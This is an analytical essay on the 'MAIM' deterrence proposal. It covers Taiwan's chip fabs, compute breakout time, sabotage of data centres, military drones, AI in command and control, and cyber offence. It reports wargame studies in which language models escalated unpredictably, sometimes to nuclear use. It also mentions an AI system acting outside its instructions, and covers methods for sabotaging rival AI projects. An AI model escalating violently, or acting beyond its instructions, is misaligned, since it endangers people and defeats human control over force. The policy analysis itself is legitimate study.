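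- China may not believe it. Taiwan would have to destroy its most valuable industry just as its people faced defeat. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, judge the threat to have limited credibility. An automatic trigger would make it more believable, but it could also go off by mistake.
- It is unnecessary. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the fabs cannot run for long without American machines and support, which Washington could simply withhold. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also prefers an embargo, partly because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles.
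- It helps Chinese propaganda. In 2023 Chinese state media accused America of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The Council on Foreign Relations fears that such talk will make the Taiwanese less willing to resist.

AI weakens the proposal further. The proposal assumes that losing the fabs would hurt China badly, but export controls have already cut China off from much of their output, while American AI companies depend on it. If Beijing invaded partly to stop an American bid for superintelligence, blowing up the fabs would help it do so.

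### Could AI turn the fabs into a target?

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the fullest case that moving chipmaking to America could make Taiwan less safe. America's narrow lead in AI relies on Taiwanese chips that China cannot freely buy. If Chinese leaders decided that America was close to AGI and that they could not catch up, they might want to cut off those chips. Taking Taiwan would do that and also achieve unification. Stratechery similarly argues that China has had good reason to wait, because its military and industrial advantages over Taiwan grow every year. But if America seems likely to develop AI that matters in war, waiting becomes the riskier choice.

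This is close to the logic of MAIM, under which states sabotage AI projects that threaten their survival. The fabs are an obvious target because they are a bottleneck for American AI and are much closer to China than to America. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, which suggests that leaders are more willing to consider preventive attacks than to order them.

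Taking Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop an AI project. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that an invasion would delay advanced AI by years, because the fabs would shut down or stop exporting. But an invasion wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres. If those were enough for an intelligence recursion that took only months, the invasion would come too late to stop it.

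If the Chinese government feared an imminent breakthrough, it would do better to attack the data centres than Taiwan's fabs, and a cyberattack costs far less than an invasion. The fabs are a more sensible target if Beijing expects the contest to last for years, but even then it could use a blockade or covert sabotage instead of invading.

There is little evidence that China's leaders think about Taiwan this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect political considerations to come first. They note that China's economy is fragile, that its armed forces have little combat experience, and that Beijing may believe the excitement about AGI is overblown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cautions that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. Statements about AI by American officials and companies could therefore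 affect Taiwan's safety, regardless of what they build.

AI seems a weak reason for China to start a war it would otherwise avoid, but a better reason to attack sooner if it already expects to attack at some point.

### When would Taiwan be in most danger?

Onshoring reduces both America's need to defend Taiwan's fabs and China's gain from destroying them. Suppose America's dependence on Taiwan's chips makes it 20 percentage points more likely to intervene, and China would lose 100 units if it did. The chips add 20 units to China's expected loss from an attack. If America could supply 40 percent of its own chips, and its dependence fell in proportion, Taiwan's chips would add only 12 units. China's gain from harming American AI would also shrink by 40 percent. The table shows the added loss minus that gain, so a positive number means the chips protect Taiwan.

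| China's gain from cutting off all American supply | Net effect with no domestic supply | Net effect with 40% domestic supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 20 − 10 = +10 | 12 − 6 = +6 |
| 50 units | 20 − 50 = −30 | 12 − 30 = −18 |

In this example, onshoring weakens whatever effect the chips already have, so it makes Taiwan less safe if they protect the island and safer if they attract an attack. Real governments won't respond so smoothly. For instance, American willingness to fight might hardly change for years and then drop suddenly once the United States felt secure.

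The two views also imply different periods of greatest danger. If the silicon shield works, Taiwan is safest now, while America needs it most, and China has a reason to wait until the Arizona fabs have made America less willing to fight. The danger would then grow during the 2030s. If Taiwan's fabs are a target, the most dangerous years are those before America can manage without them, and China has a reason to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect America to achieve much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They point out that Xi has told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

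Planned chip projects in America would also change less than either view tends to assume. Jacobs reports that they would give America only about 10 percent of the world's chip production by 2030. Taiwan would still make most advanced chips, so it would keep much of its protection and remain a possible target.

China's public statements don't show which view is right. China objected to the January trade deal, but said this was because it opposes any agreement between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing.

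The United States can act before settling whether onshoring makes Taiwan less safe. If it convinced China that it would defend Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, an attack during the transition would be riskier for China, and Taiwan would regain some of the protection that onshoring later removes. Lutnick makes China harder to convince when he suggests that American protection depends on keeping the president happy.

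## Does a large domestic chip supply shorten the path to a superintelligence bid?

A stock of AI chips that protects the United States against the loss of Taiwan would also help it build superintelligence. The United States may have no plan to do so, but China has to consider how the chips could be used as well as how they are being used now.

Nuclear strategists know this problem because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that has the machines but no bomb has a latent capability, or nuclear latency. Its breakout time is how long it would need to turn what it has into the capability that others fear. For nuclear weapons, analysts usually count only the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time needed to build the bomb.

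### Breakout time for a bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time depends on a country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its starting stockpile.

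How long a country needs to make material for a bomb can depend more on how enriched its uranium already is than on its centrifuges. One calculation in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* assumes that each kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 17.7 units of enrichment work, which is about right for a country that starts with 20 percent uranium. At that rate, a plant that does 6,000 units a year could make enough material for one bomb a month. From natural uranium, each kilogram takes roughly 170 units, so the same plant would need more than nine months to make enough for its first bomb.

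The 2015 nuclear agreement therefore limited both Iran's uranium stockpile and its centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67 percent enrichment and enrich with 5,060 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. These limits kept its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By March 2022, the American estimate of Iran's breakout time was as little as one week, the Congressional Research Service reports.

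### Does being close to a bomb keep a country safe?

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counts 33 countries that have at some time had plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons, according to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute. Fuhrmann thinks that a country can gain influence from such plants without a bomb in three ways:

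- Proliferation: it threatens to build a bomb if others provoke it.
- Delayed attack: it threatens to build a bomb and then use it in retaliation.
- Doubt: it comes so close to a bomb that its enemies cannot be sure it has none.

To test whether this works, he studied pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010 and compared their votes at the United Nations. When one rival acquired the technology without racing for a bomb, their votes became 8 to 12 percent more similar over at least the next six years, but their votes became 10 to 32 percent less similar when it was racing. He also found that latent states that showed restraint faced fewer crises, while those that raced for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack and set off arms races.

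Mehta and Whitlark, using their own data, concluded more pessimistically in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The studies may disagree partly because Fuhrmann separates restrained programmes from the rest. But a rival has to guess whether a programme is restrained, without the hindsight Fuhrmann had. UN votes are also a rather indirect measure of whether one country is afraid to attack another.

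Iran shows how much depends on what a rival believes about a country's intentions. In April 2025, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, judged Iran technically well placed to deter an attack, but noted that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. The strikes on Iran came two months later. Japan can also produce bomb material on a large scale, but few people think it is racing to arm, and nobody has attacked it. Two cases prove little, but they fit Fuhrmann's view that reassurance matters as much as technology. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still lists reassurance as one of three conditions for latent deterrence to succeed.

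The benefits of latency probably apply less well to AI than the dangers do. America could threaten to start a superintelligence bid if China attacked Taiwan, but under MAIM that threat would give China a reason to sabotage American data centres first. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, the longer a punishment takes to carry out, the more chances its target has to prevent it.

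America would also find it hard to look restrained. All the major American AI laboratories have said that AGI or superintelligence is their goal, as AI Frontiers points out, while leading Chinese laboratories talk about their country's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Fuhrmann calls a nuclear programme unrestrained only if a country's political leaders have decided to build the bomb. The American laboratories' goals alone would not meet that standard, but a worried rival might not distinguish them from a government decision.

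### The same arithmetic for chips

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Their purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists, but a superpower can look at another superpower's chips in the same way. The time needed to train a model is:

time = required operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used in training. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest training runs that outsiders have estimated for 2025. With 500,000 such chips at 40 percent utilisation, the calculation is:

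5 × 10^26 ÷ (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A country with five million of these chips could do the same with a tenth of them and leave the rest to its businesses. A rival that can see all the chips but not how each group is being used may therefore plan as if the 29 days could start at any time.

A model that a laboratory has already trained is AI's equivalent of partly enriched uranium. Building on it takes fewer further operations than starting from nothing, so the laboratory's breakout time can be short even if the original model took years of work.

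### How much compute do America and China have?

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which express the speed of different chips as a number of H100s. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch's figures, puts America's share of frontier AI compute at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If those shares apply to all 16 million, America had about 12 million and China about 2.4 million.

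These are rough estimates. They may count compute that American companies own in other countries, and peak speed doesn't measure a chip's memory or its connections to other chips. The stock has also grown since. Shipments of Google's AI chips through Broadcom, which helps design them, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly as much as China's entire estimated stock nine months earlier.

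The table applies the formula to the end-2025 figures, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| Operations required | 10% of America's chips | 10% of China's chips | 50% of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 12 days | 60 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^27 | 4 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 5 × 10^28 | 3.3 years | 16.5 years | 3.3 years |

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, so it is unclear which row of the table applies. The requirement may be far below or far above the table's range, and present methods may not be enough at any scale. But in every row, America can do with a tenth of its chips what China can do only with half. Diverting half of a country's chips would disrupt the businesses that depend on them, and outsiders would probably notice. Diverting a tenth could pass for an ordinary commercial decision, so a large stock makes a bid easier to hide as well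 as faster.

The times in the table are also falling. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. If a country's stock triples while the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds, a time of 3.3 years falls to a ninth of that, or about four and a half months.

The table treats all of a country's chips as interchangeable, but a single training run works best on chips with fast connections at one site or a few. The gap between the two countries is wider at the level of individual sites. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months.

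Most of the world's chips do not belong to companies trying to build superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71 percent of the world's compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent much of it to other businesses. Google and Meta also run frontier laboratories, but a government that wanted everything these companies own would have to break many contracts, which other countries would notice. This protection may not last, because the laboratories are buying and renting compute faster than everyone else. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

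The number of chips matters more for breakout time than where they come from. While Taiwan's fabs are working, American companies can buy from them, so a fab in Arizona shortens the path to superintelligence only if it adds to the total supply. If Taiwan's chips stopped coming, Arizona would keep the American stock growing, and after a maiming attack it would help to replace what was destroyed. China depends more on domestic chips, such as the Huawei processors at Horinger, because American export controls restrict what it can buy. A bigger domestic supply would therefore shorten China's path more directly than America's.

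### Automated research leaves a smaller footprint

The formula describes a training run, but Hendrycks and colleagues are more afraid of an intelligence recursion, which could begin without a large run. In their example, a laboratory makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They calculate that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

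*Superintelligence Strategy* does not say how many chips its 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would need. If each copy took 10, they would need 100,000 chips, less than 1 percent of America's stock at the end of 2025. At 100 chips each, they would need about 8 percent. Testing the copies' ideas would also take chips, perhaps many more than running the copies, so a country with a large stock would still have an advantage. But the copies themselves could run on chips already used to serve customers, without any new equipment.

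### What could a rival see?

Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Few civilian activities need uranium enriched to 90 percent, so a country that enriches well beyond what its reactors need gives reason for suspicion. Inspectors have no comparable measure for chips, because a chip looks the same whether it is running a bank's customer service or designing the next AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information, which it could get by, for example, requiring sellers to identify their customers.

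A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, Washington sees China stockpiling chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence bid, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service. A government that mainly counts chips might also make the opposite mistake and miss a bid that depends on a better algorithm. There was a similar surprise in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than American ones. Officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

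Hendrycks and colleagues defend compute as a guide by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to create a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that chips matter, but it concerns compute already used on a particular model. A rival counting data centres sees only the compute that somebody owns, so the correlation can help it estimate what a country could do with its chips but not what the country is doing with them.

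The lack of a clear threshold makes this uncertainty more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Delaney gives the slow growth of installed compute as an example. A government that followed the proposal's advice on chips would be advancing in this way, even if it didn't intend to.

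Hendrycks and Khoja's replies also apply here: a recursion would take months or longer, and a threat needs no precise boundary. Delaney supports the second reply with the example of Russian pilots, who don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down and are probably more careful as a result. A state can also show its rival where the limit is by starting with minor sabotage, before anyone does serious damage.

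These replies work better for a recursion at a known laboratory than for a growing stock of chips. A warning shot at a Russian jet responds to something the jet is doing, whereas a warning attack on a commercial data centre would punish a country for what it might do later. The company that owned the data centre might not know what it was supposed to stop.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a threshold well before a recursion, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to see than automated research, and a rival would have more time to respond. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also make domestic chipmaking, one of the competitiveness measures, a reason for sabotage, since the threshold would cover activity such as building a new fab in Arizona.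 If governments want the earlier warning, they will have to agree on how many chips each side may make, and the case for onshoring will then hold only up to that limit.

### Would more data centres make sabotage harder?

Hendrycks and colleagues include chip fabs among the targets for covert sabotage, because a blackmailed insider could tamper with production there. But sabotaging a fab, like invading Taiwan, would not affect chips already in data centres, so a rival would have to act years before a bid, when it would have the least evidence of one. Onshoring also changes the risk for the saboteur, because an attack on a fab in Arizona is an attack on American soil. If there were a second or third fab, it could keep working after the first had stopped.

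A saboteur has to disable a very large share of an existing chip stock to delay a run substantially. Suppose a country has five million chips spread over many sites, and the run its rival fears would take 500,000 chips 29 days. If the rival disables 90 percent of the chips, the remaining 500,000 can still finish the run just as fast. To stretch the run to a year, the rival would have to disable more than 99 percent.

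Real attacks have fallen far short of that. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to attack all at once, because several companies run them and use different kinds of hardware. In the exercises that MIRI's critique describes, players representing America and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. The exercises had a limited number of players, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

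Delaney points out that compute is currently very centralised, which favours the saboteur. A state could scatter its chips to protect them, but chips at distant sites work together more slowly on one model. This slowdown matters less for a recursion, because many copies of an AI can work separately.

The saboteur could also leave the chips intact and attack their power or cooling, or claim to have hidden malicious code in a model, which might make the owner afraid to use it in war. At the extreme, Delaney considers a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across much of a continent however widely a country had spread its data centres. Few governments would risk nuclear war to delay a training run, so this option does little to make an ordinary threat of sabotage believable.

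A commenter defending the paper on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states that valued stability might agree to keep their compute centralised. Commercial growth makes that harder, because companies often want data centres close to their customers and spread over several regions, so that a local failure doesn't interrupt service. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres far from cities, to protect people if a rival strikes. A country that let the market choose the sites would probably end up with more data centres, and nearer to cities, where an attack would kill more people and a threat to attack would be less credible.

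A larger chip industry probably weakens the threat of sabotage even if nobody builds a bunker. The effect is limited for now because training depends heavily on a few very large sites. It will grow if laboratories get better at training across many sites, or if automated research does not need large training runs.

### From designs to weapons

A country that has made enough uranium for a bomb must still build the weapon. Crisis Group estimated that Iran would need another 6 to 18 months to turn the uranium into a metal core, surround it with explosives and fit the weapon to a missile. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, wanted negotiators to consider this longer path, which he called "effective breakout", as well as the time needed to make the uranium.

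A superintelligence bid may have a similar second stage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation", but a design for a new drone or missile defence threatens nobody until factories have produced it in quantity. The total time therefore includes both building the superintelligence and manufacturing what it designs. Suppose one country needs 1 month for the first stage and 24 for the second, while its rival needs 5 and 12. The rival gets superintelligence four months later but has the new weapons eight months earlier, after 17 months instead of 25.

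Drone factories are hard to separate from a superintelligence bid in this respect, because their production lines and skilled workers could shorten the second stage. The same is true of shipyards, machine-tool makers and much of ordinary manufacturing. China is stronger than America in many of these industries, so an American lead in chips would not automatically become a military lead.

The second stage also helps the side that is behind, because it leaves time to respond after the first stage has finished. A state that expects its rival to need two years to produce new weapons has less reason to attack data centres at the first sign of a recursion. If the rival already has the factories, the state has to act sooner.

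Some weapons can be made without a factory, though. MIRI's example of a decisive advantage is a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, which a superintelligence could produce on the chips it already had. If it also used cyberattacks to hold back the rival's AI project, the four-month lead in the example could matter more than the eight months lost in the factories. A government that feared this kind of weapon most would focus on its rival's chips and largely disregard its industrial capacity.

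## Can a military adopt AI weapons without weakening deterrence?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that armed forces use AI in drones, in command and control (gathering information, making decisions and passing on orders), and in cyber offence. A country could otherwise waste a research lead, as happened to Britain, which introduced the first tanks in the First World War but fell behind when Germany adopted them more systematically.

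Military AI affects two kinds of deterrence. Conventional deterrence discourages attacks such as invasions by making them likely to fail or to bring unacceptable losses. MAIM is meant to discourage bids for superintelligence, and it depends on rivals being able to recognise and sabotage them. An AI weapon could strengthen conventional deterrence and still undermine MAIM, for example if it made a rival fear for its nuclear forces or needed the same data centres as a superintelligence bid.

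| Measure | Does it need frontier models? | Does it threaten nuclear forces or data centres? | Can a rival tell it from a superintelligence bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Command and control | Increasingly | Indirectly, by finding targets | Only partly |
| Cyber offence | Increasingly | Yes | Hardly |

### Why buy so many drones?

The simplest argument for drones is their low cost. If a drone costs $3,000 and one in ten destroys its target, destroying a target costs $30,000 on average, while a Javelin anti-tank missile costs roughly $200,000. A missile that shoots down a cheap drone may also cost the defender many times more than the drone cost the attacker.

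Most of the evidence that drones work comes from Ukraine. Its defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026, according to Головне в Україні's *У 2026 році українські дрони уразили понад 300 тисяч російських військових* (2026). The monthly figure stayed between 26,000 and 34,000. DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, stores a video of each hit, and Brave1, a government technology group, checks it. Ukraine also claims to have shot down 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures while it is at war, and two videos may show the same casualty. But even if the true number of casualties were half the claim, drones would still be among the war's most important weapons.

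The main American programme, Drone Dominance, is much smaller. It is a two-year, $1.1 billion competition to buy attack drones that explode when they reach their target. Soldiers fly the competing models in trials called Gauntlets, and the companies that score highest get the largest orders. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports that the Pentagon wants to raise its orders from 30,000 to 150,000 drones a phase while cutting the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000.

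The drones have improved quickly. Only 24 percent of those in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres, but all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon bought about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second. Military Times reports that 14,000 of the new orders went to Neros, which drone racers founded in 2023.

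Deliveries are behind schedule. The companies were supposed to complete their first orders within four and a half months. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months, the Pentagon's tracking website showed 13,440 deliveries out of 22,320 drones ordered, and only three of the eleven companies had finished. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027, but Travis Metz, deputy director of the unit that helps run the programme, expects fewer than that to be ordered by February, according to LB.ua's *F-Drones отримала від США додаткове замовлення на поставку FPV-дронів F10* (2026). The first two phases would supply 90,000 drones, which is how many Russian drones Ukraine says it shoots down in a little over two months.

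American forces have received far more equipment for stopping drones than for attacking with them. A separate Pentagon office sent over 25,000 systems, costing about $782 million, to the command responsible for the Middle East in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and just over 1,300 were attack drones.

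### Can America build drones without Chinese parts?

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for important drone parts, which China could withhold in a war. China used this leverage on a small scale in October 2024, when it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

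Since 2019, Congress has barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and certain other parts. Roblin thinks these rules are the most likely reason for the late deliveries, because few companies outside China make enough motors, batteries, sensors and navigation systems. Ukraine and Russia can build millions of drones a year because they use cheap Chinese parts. The programme's designers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to invest in making parts. The plan may well work, since a motor factory is much cheaper and quicker to build than a chip fab, but it means accepting fewer drones now for a safer supply later.

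Allies can fill part of the gap. The Pentagon received 2,000 F10 drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones in July 2026 and has ordered another 1,320. But as LB.ua points out, the company needs Ukraine's permission to export them, and Ukraine may need the drones more urgently for its own war.

### Do drones put MAIM at risk?

Training AI for a drone takes far less computation than training a frontier model. Neros's Archer can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Training a model to recognise targets by showing it 100,000 pictures 300 times each, for example, would take 3 × 10^18 operations if each showing took 100 billion. A single H100 chip at 40 percent utilisation would finish in about two hours. A frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes more than 100 million times as many. Engineers would need many attempts and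 more varied pictures to make a reliable weapon, but a drone company would still have no reason to own a frontier data centre.

Most of the drones America is buying have a range of 15 kilometres, which is enough for a front line but too short to reach the targets that matter to MAIM, such as a rival's missile bases. But cheap drones have sometimes hit strategic targets. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to several Russian air bases and attacked bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said drone strikes had damaged three of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That cheap drones can carry out a maiming attack supports the threat of sabotage, but it also means that a drone attack near an air base or data centre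 could look like the start of a much larger attack.

A rival could easily distinguish a drone factory from a superintelligence project. The greater danger is that drones might cross a disputed border or misread a situation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest hotlines and regular exchanges to prevent this, and they regard mass production of drones as nearly inevitable. Schmidt, a coauthor, has invested in the drone industry, but their case for drones is mostly sound regardless, since both sides in Ukraine reached the same conclusion from combat.

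### What does AI do in command and control?

Modern armies collect more information than people can read. In September 2026 Ukrainian forces recorded 1.8 million mission results in DELTA, or about 40 a minute. AI can help at several stages between a sensor and an order:

1. It finds vehicles, launchers and other objects in satellite and drone images.
2. It compares reports from different sensors, so that three sightings of one launcher do not become three launchers.
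3. It summarises the results alongside written intelligence and answers officers' questions.
4. It ranks possible targets and suggests which unit could strike each one.
5. It passes the plan to a commander, who approves, changes or rejects it.

Small specialised models can handle much of the first two stages, but the later ones increasingly use large language models from the leading laboratories. In Palantir's Maven Smart System, American analysts could pass satellite and drone images to Anthropic's Claude for analysis, according to Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*. Kurir's sources say that this work included identifying possible targets, and that Claude supported operations against Iran.

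Pentagon policy encourages this dependence. The AI strategy that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued in January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military and for the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also includes a project to develop AI agents for planning and managing battles. In August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's department-wide AI website (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

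Command software threatens nuclear forces because it can find launchers whether they carry conventional or nuclear warheads. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either, so a system that learns to find the conventionally armed ones will also find the nuclear-armed ones, even if its owner only wants to defend ships. A rival can see the contracts and data centres, but must guess how much the software has improved.

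### When should a human have to approve?

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, both before development and again before use. American policy separately requires human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

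Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that approval of every minor engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks, partly because constant requests could reduce an officer's job to clicking "accept, accept, accept". If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, checking each for five minutes would take 83 hours. At 30 seconds each, one officer could get through them in about eight hours, but would probably miss most of the mistakes. It is sensible to reserve human attention for the decisions that could start a larger war.

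Those decisions are hard to recognise in advance. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's warning system against nuclear attack. An automated system might classify a strike like this as an ordinary attack on a radar. Commanders would therefore need a list of sensitive targets before the fighting starts, covering early-warning radars, nuclear bases and large data centres. The software would have to block attacks on anything on the list unless a senior human approved them.

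### Could machines start a war too fast to stop?

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large automated sale led other programs to sell and to respond to each other's trades. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

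If two states let their systems answer every attack with one that is 20 percent stronger, the attacks will be about 38 times as strong as the first after 20 responses. If humans made the decisions and took a day over each one, reaching that point would take nearly three weeks, which would give diplomats time to act. At 30 seconds per response, it would take ten minutes. Arsenals and systems have limits, but nobody can impose a pause on both sides of a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

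In a 2020 RAND wargame, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, human players commanded forces with autonomous weapons in a crisis in East Asia. The players signaled their resolve by varying how much autonomy the weapons had, and the machines' speed led to escalation that nobody intended. A single game can show how such escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

Later experiments put language models in charge of the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), eight copies of a model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attacks. The researchers tested five models of the GPT-4 generation in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in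 rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and no careful military would use such a model.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models of the same period with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups largely agreed on the general approach but differed in particular actions and in how much violence they treated as allowed by their instructions.

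Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models, which laboratories have also since replaced. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for military targets. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

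No government proposes to let a chatbot decide on nuclear war, and a model that knows or suspects it is in a game may take risks that it would not recommend to a real commander. The experiments are better evidence of how models might advise officers than of how they would make that decision. An officer who asks a model for options under time pressure may receive more violent ones than a cautious colleague would offer. Payne's result on threats is a particular problem for MAIM, which assumes that a credible threat of sabotage will make a rival stop.

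### Is cyber offence a deterrent or a superweapon?

MAIM depends on cyber offence more than on any other military measure. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't have to bomb data centres. But their list of possible superweapons includes an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state might build a cyber capability to stop a rival's training run, while the rival fears it will be used against its power grid and nuclear command systems.

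Cyber sabotage doesn't always require advanced AI, as Stuxnet showed, but the leading models are becoming useful for it. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. As defenders use better models to find and repair weaknesses, attackers will need better ones to keep up.

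A state that wants the best tools for sabotaging a superintelligence bid has a reason to train the best models, which requires large data centres and frontier researchers. Its rival will see much the same activity as it would if the state were making a bid itself. The rival then has a reason to expand its own cyber programme, which the first state will find just as hard to tell apart from a bid.

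Cyberweapons are also hard to display. A government can parade a missile without making it useless, but if it reveals how it would enter a rival's data centre, the rival can fix the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. States would have to convey that readiness in general terms, and rivals might easily overestimate or underestimate it.

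Human approval could work better in cyber operations than on a battlefield. Cyber units usually study a target long before they attack it, so political leaders can decide in advance that nobody may interfere with nuclear systems, power grids or data centres without their consent. An AI system that acts outside its instructions could still break this rule, and the victim might not believe the attack was an accident.

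### Which data centres count as military?

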